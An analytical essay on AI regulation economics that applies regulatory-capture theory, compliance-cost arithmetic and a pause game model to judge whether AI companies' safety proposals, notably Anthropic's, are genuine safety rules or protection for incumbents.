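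A pause is easier to reach when the winner's advantage, W, is smaller. If W falls from 1 to 0.7 in the middle row, both states pause once C is above 2.7 instead of 4.3. A promise to share the benefits of AI could lower W, while threats to dominate the loser would raise it. This is a difficulty for Amodei's plan, which asks China to cooperate on safety while keeping export controls in place. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and uphold an American monopoly. He also quotes Trump, who rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", which is roughly the belief that W equals 1.

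Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging. They cite expert warnings, the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023, and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. This evidence shows that concern has grown, but not that either government's C has passed a threshold. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

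A "moratorium" in their game is also milder than the word suggests, because if both states pause, one of them still wins safely. The game therefore describes a slow, careful race better than it describes the ban that Sanders and Casar want, under which nobody would win. It treats each state as a single player that chooses once, and it assumes that the loser stops when the other state wins. In practice, the two governments would need to keep checking on each other. The AI incident hotline that they agreed to establish in September limits neither side, but bad news shared over it from either side's laboratories could raise both governments' estimates of C.

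## Telling a safety rule from protection for an incumbent

A rule can lower R and still enrich the company that proposed it. Incumbents, firms already established in a market, may gain from requirements that newcomers find costly, and several people now asking for limits on AI run such firms. Economists have studied this problem in older industries for more than fifty years, and their work helps identify which details of a rule to check.

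### How a rule can pay its proposer

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Keeping new firms out often benefits a powerful industry more than a subsidy does, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. Stigler noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938, and that the agency insuring bank deposits had cut the entry of new banks by 60 per cent.

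One of his examples was the limits that every American state had placed on the size and weight of trucks by the early 1930s. These limits protected the roads, but they also protected the railways from a new competitor. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The same load does the same damage to a road either way, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways. Across the country, though, states with better roads allowed heavier four-wheel trucks, which suggests that legislators also cared about road damage. Public and commercial interests can shape the same rule, and the commercial interest may show only in the details.

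According to a critique on ProMarket, Stigler goes too far when he says industries acquire regulation "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the claim, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Rules that do some good can still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which big companies can afford far more easily than small ones. American banking reforms after the financial crisis were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

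Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a large company might prefer such rules to a price war. Selling below cost loses money now in the hope of profits later, whereas a mandatory standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the company that wants it. In their model, a dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow. If a rule makes each sale more expensive for the small firms, they sell less, and the dominant firm can charge more without losing sales. Their equations imply that its price can rise by

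**Rivals' extra cost per sale × (1 − m) × f ÷ ((1 − m) × f + b)**

where m is the dominant firm's market share, f is the percentage by which the small firms' output grows when the price rises by 1 per cent, and b is the percentage by which buyers cut back. With m = 0.6, f = 2 and b = 0.8, the price rises by half of the rivals' extra cost. A rule that costs the rivals $10 a sale then pays the dominant firm as long as its own average cost rises by less than $5.

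Businesses that would profit from a law often need allies who support it on moral grounds to win votes. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* takes its title from American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on principle, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal drink while the bars were shut. Yandle also noticed that regulators like simple, uniform rules, which are easy to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness". For example, London's weavers in the thirteenth century got a clause in Magna Carta that required all cloth to have the same dimensions as London's.

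### The same cost for a large and a small developer

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year for staff, tests and audits. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. If the smaller developer would otherwise make a profit of 10 per cent, or $10 million, the law would leave it with a $10 million loss.

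This is a fixed cost, so it doesn't depend on how much a company sells. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory mostly dealt with costs that rise with each sale. A fixed cost gives a small developer no reason to raise its prices while it stays in business. It protects the incumbent mainly by making small developers close, sell themselves or never start.

A size threshold changes the result:

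| Annual revenue | No threshold | Only above $100 million | Only above $500 million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 million | 20% | Exempt | Exempt |
| $200 million | 10% | 10% | Exempt |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The higher threshold spares the developers for which the law would be a serious burden, but it also creates a sudden drop in profit for companies that cross it. A company with a 10 per cent margin makes $50 million on revenue of $500 million. Just above the threshold, compliance costs of $20 million reduce its profit to $30 million, and its revenue has to reach $700 million before it makes $50 million again. Lawmakers can make the drop more gradual by phasing in the duties.

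Revenue can also be the wrong measure. A developer that earns $100 million but spends $2 billion of its investors' money on AI would pay only 1 per cent of its budget to comply. Exempting it would do little for competition at the frontier and could leave a dangerous model outside the law. Delay may matter more to such a company than fees. If it has no older model to sell and spends $50 million a month, a three-month wait before release costs it $150 million, while an incumbent keeps selling its previous model.

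### The accusations against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post prompted the attack, called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

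Sacks's reasons became more specific over the next year. In August 2026 he warned that a regulator would make AI models wait for approval and would handicap America against China. In October he objected to a bill drafted by Anthropic that treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his view that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups. After Amodei published his five principles, Sacks wrote that they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that wouldn't work for the many small custom models businesses use (Axios, reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

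The fixed-cost argument is sound economics, as the example of the $20 million law suggests. But Amodei's principles are meant only for frontier companies, so the objection depends on whether the legal definition would cover other companies too. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if Congress limited them to true frontier companies. The disagreement about capture is therefore partly about where to set the threshold, which is easier to settle than a disagreement about motives.

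A fixed computing threshold covers more companies over time. If the price of computing power halved every two years, a training run that costs $50 million now would cost $12.5 million in four years, and many more companies could afford it. Anthropic's policy paper paired the 10²⁵ figure with a minimum for revenue or research spending, which would exempt most start-ups, but a bill that relied on the computing figure alone would have no such exemption.

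Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic. He noted in September that Amodei's worries, though sincere, had not led him to delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf's most practical objection is to how embedded evaluators would be paid. If they earn far less than the staff beside them, they may hope for a job at the company they are checking. If the company's backers pay them as much as the staff, they depend on the people they are supposed to watch.

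The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. These links don't prove that either evaluator is biased. But a law that required outside evaluation on that scale would cost a developer $200 million a year, ten times the figure in the example and twice the small developer's revenue. A law could require much less, but legislators would have to specify how much.

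### Whether a freeze fixes the ranking

Smaller developers also object that a slowdown would entrench the leading companies, even if compliance were free. David Bellamy, who works at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, said that rivals locked out like this can only sell themselves to the incumbent or close. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a slowdown that companies coordinate privately because it would favour those that already have the most computing power, capital and customers.

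How far they are right depends on the kind of freeze. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six months is a gap of seven points:

- If nobody may train a better model than its own current one, the gap stays at seven points for as long as the freeze lasts.
- If everyone develops at half speed, the gap is still seven points, but it now takes 12 months to cover instead of six. The slowdown has doubled the lead.
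- If nobody may go beyond the leader's present level, a follower that keeps its old pace draws level after six months. It can't overtake, but the leader has lost its advantage.

The complaint is therefore strongest against a complete halt and fairly strong against an even slowdown. A cap at the leader's level helps followers catch up, so an incumbent seeking protection has little reason to want one.

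Companies can also win customers by charging less. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World’s Global Superpowers*, Nathan Leamer of the advocacy group Build American AI accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that entrench it, but he argues that most businesses don't need the best AI. He thinks a model with 80 per cent of the capability at 20 per cent of the price would take far more of the market than a slightly better one at a premium price. If he's right, followers could still grow during a freeze.

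A fixed ranking hurts the companies behind the leader, but it raises the risk of disaster only if the leader is worse than they are. In the running example with the worse leader, normal competition might lower p from 0.6 to 0.35 and R from 0.26 to 0.235. A halt that kept the leader in front until development resumed would forgo that 0.025 reduction in R. The halt could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make everyone's models safer.

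### The replies

Anthropic's main reply is that it has asked for exemptions for small companies. Its chief executive wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that Anthropic supported the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and had proposed an early version of it. The threshold rose while the bill was in the legislature. One California State Assembly analysis describes an amendment that set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, and a later one gives $500 million. In the table of compliance costs, that change exempts the developer with $200 million in revenue from a burden of 10 per cent.

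This counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, since a company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them. But exemptions are also politically useful. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei said Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. Stigler found that small firms often get generous terms when government hands out benefits. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 per cent, yet the scheme protected the industry from foreign oil. An exemption for tiny companies can likewise leave the leader's nearest rivals with a heavy burden.

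The second reply is that Anthropic has made sacrifices, such as turning away Chinese-owned customers and delaying its next model. InfoCom reports that dozens of its technical staff have moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will join them. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic takes the danger seriously, though some also benefit it commercially, for example by reducing distillation by Chinese rivals. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a near-term sacrifice and sometimes doesn't, and that in some cases it had little choice.

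In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Reed Albergotti (2025), who has covered the industry for years, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reports a criticism from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but thinks the company's existence makes it seem acceptable for anybody to build AI. Sincerity settles less than either side suggests, since the bootleggers in Yandle's story made money even though the Baptists were sincere.

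A self-interested proposal can still be right. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, compares AI to restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules.

In the running example, a common rule that cut everyone's risk by a third lowered R from 0.26 to 0.173, regardless of who profits. Suppose the rule also drove out the safest rivals, so that rF would have been 0.25 without the one-third cut. R would then be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.167 = 0.187, still well below 0.26. R doesn't include higher prices or less choice, which would also count against the rule, so the person deciding has to weigh them separately.

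### When talk of a race with China serves to block rules

Companies also lobby against regulation, and for years they have cited China as a reason. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the argument to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians that SB 1047, the state's safety-testing bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and its head used the same argument against state AI laws.

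OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, and used China to argue for every policy it wanted, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2017 Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In August 2025 Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that it says would help China. Brockman later signed the White House Accord and, with Altman, called for shared limits on superintelligence.

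Transformer also questions whether China is racing to build AGI. China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy, though the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build it. Transformer discloses an interest of its own, which is that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links to Anthropic. Its examples of lobbying are mostly public statements that anyone can check, so the funding matters more for its interpretation of China's aims.

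People cite competition with China on both sides of the debate over chip controls. Amodei uses it to argue for controls, and wrote in 2025 that filling Chinese data centres with American chips was a bigger threat to America's lead than one state law for the largest companies. Nvidia and Sacks use it to argue against strict controls, because they think America wins if the world depends on its technology. Anyone who opposes a safety law because China might catch up, but wants to sell China more chips, should explain why the law would help China more than the chips would. Transformer lists Sacks as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, so readers should discount his view of what helps America as much as they discount Amodei's.

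### Five checks

These cases suggest five questions to ask about a proposed restraint:

1. Does it bind its proposer at least as tightly as others? Compare the duties and also the burden, as a share of revenue or as months of delay.
2. Would the proposer still back it if it fell behind? The best evidence is what it asked for when it actually was behind.
3. Who sets and enforces the threshold? Look for who drafted the definition, who can change it, and who pays the inspectors.
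4. Can a follower that meets the standard overtake? A safety standard should let a careful follower through, whatever its rank.
5. Does the proposer gain from delay as such? An incumbent with a popular product may profit from a slow market even if nobody becomes safer.

Anthropic supports both a restraint on rivals and a common rule, so we can compare the two as proposals from the same company. The restraint on rivals would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end China's remote access to data centres, and do more to stop distillation. The common rule is Amodei's five principles.

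| Check | Controls on China | Five principles |
|---|---|---|
| Binds the proposer as tightly? | No | Yes, and perhaps more tightly while Anthropic leads |
| Would it back the rule from behind? | Probably | Probably for testing, unclear for the speed limit |
| Who sets and enforces the threshold? | The US government | The government, but Anthropic drafted a bill |
| Can a follower that complies overtake? | No | Yes, if regulators judge all models alike |
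| Does the proposer gain from delay? | Yes | Possibly |

The controls on China fail on three counts because they are meant to hold back particular developers. A Chinese company that adopted all of Anthropic's safety practices would still not get the chips. It is therefore misleading to defend the controls as a safety standard, and their supporters have to argue instead that the Chinese side is worse. The second check is of little use here, because Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition whether it was first or third among American developers.

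For the five principles, Anthropic's record is more informative. Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of the field, so his support for testing doesn't seem to depend on leading. He had reservations about SB 1047, whose precise tests he thought would soon be out of date. He came to support slowing down more recently, in the period when Anthropic reached the front. He says the reason is better models, which may be true, but the timing fits self-interest equally well. Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous AI only while it has a significant lead is another reason for doubt.

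The waiting period does little to stop rivals from overtaking the leader, because it tends to delay the leader most. The power to block a model is riskier for followers. If regulators accepted only the kind of evidence that Anthropic already produces, a rival with equally good but different safeguards could wait much longer for approval. Legislators could reduce that risk by letting developers prove safety in several ways and by setting a deadline for regulators to decide.

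### What the checks miss

A rule that binds every firm equally can still raise every firm's profits. Salop and Scheffman show that if newcomers can't easily enter, raising the costs of all firms can increase the whole industry's profits. Suppose a rule adds $10 to the cost of serving one more customer but only $6 to the average cost, and customers need the product badly enough that its price rises by $8. Every firm then gains $2 a sale at its customers' expense. The same worry motivates the lawsuit in which four customers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow down. So when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits on the same day in November, their agreement was weak evidence that none of them expected to profit. To find this kind of gain, we would have to look at prices, profits and the entry of new firms.

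The checks also don't show whether a rule reduces danger. A requirement to print a warning on every chatbot might pass all five checks and leave R at 0.26. Chip controls fail most of the checks, but they lowered R slightly in the example with three groups of developers. A failed check is a reason to ask for evidence from somebody who doesn't benefit from the rule.

These questions also can't show what later officials will do with a rule. California's revenue threshold rose fivefold before SB 53 became law, and an agency with the power to update a computing threshold could raise or lower it under pressure from whoever lobbies hardest. The answers can also change when another company takes the lead. A waiting period that burdens Anthropic more than its rivals today would favour Anthropic if OpenAI moved ahead.
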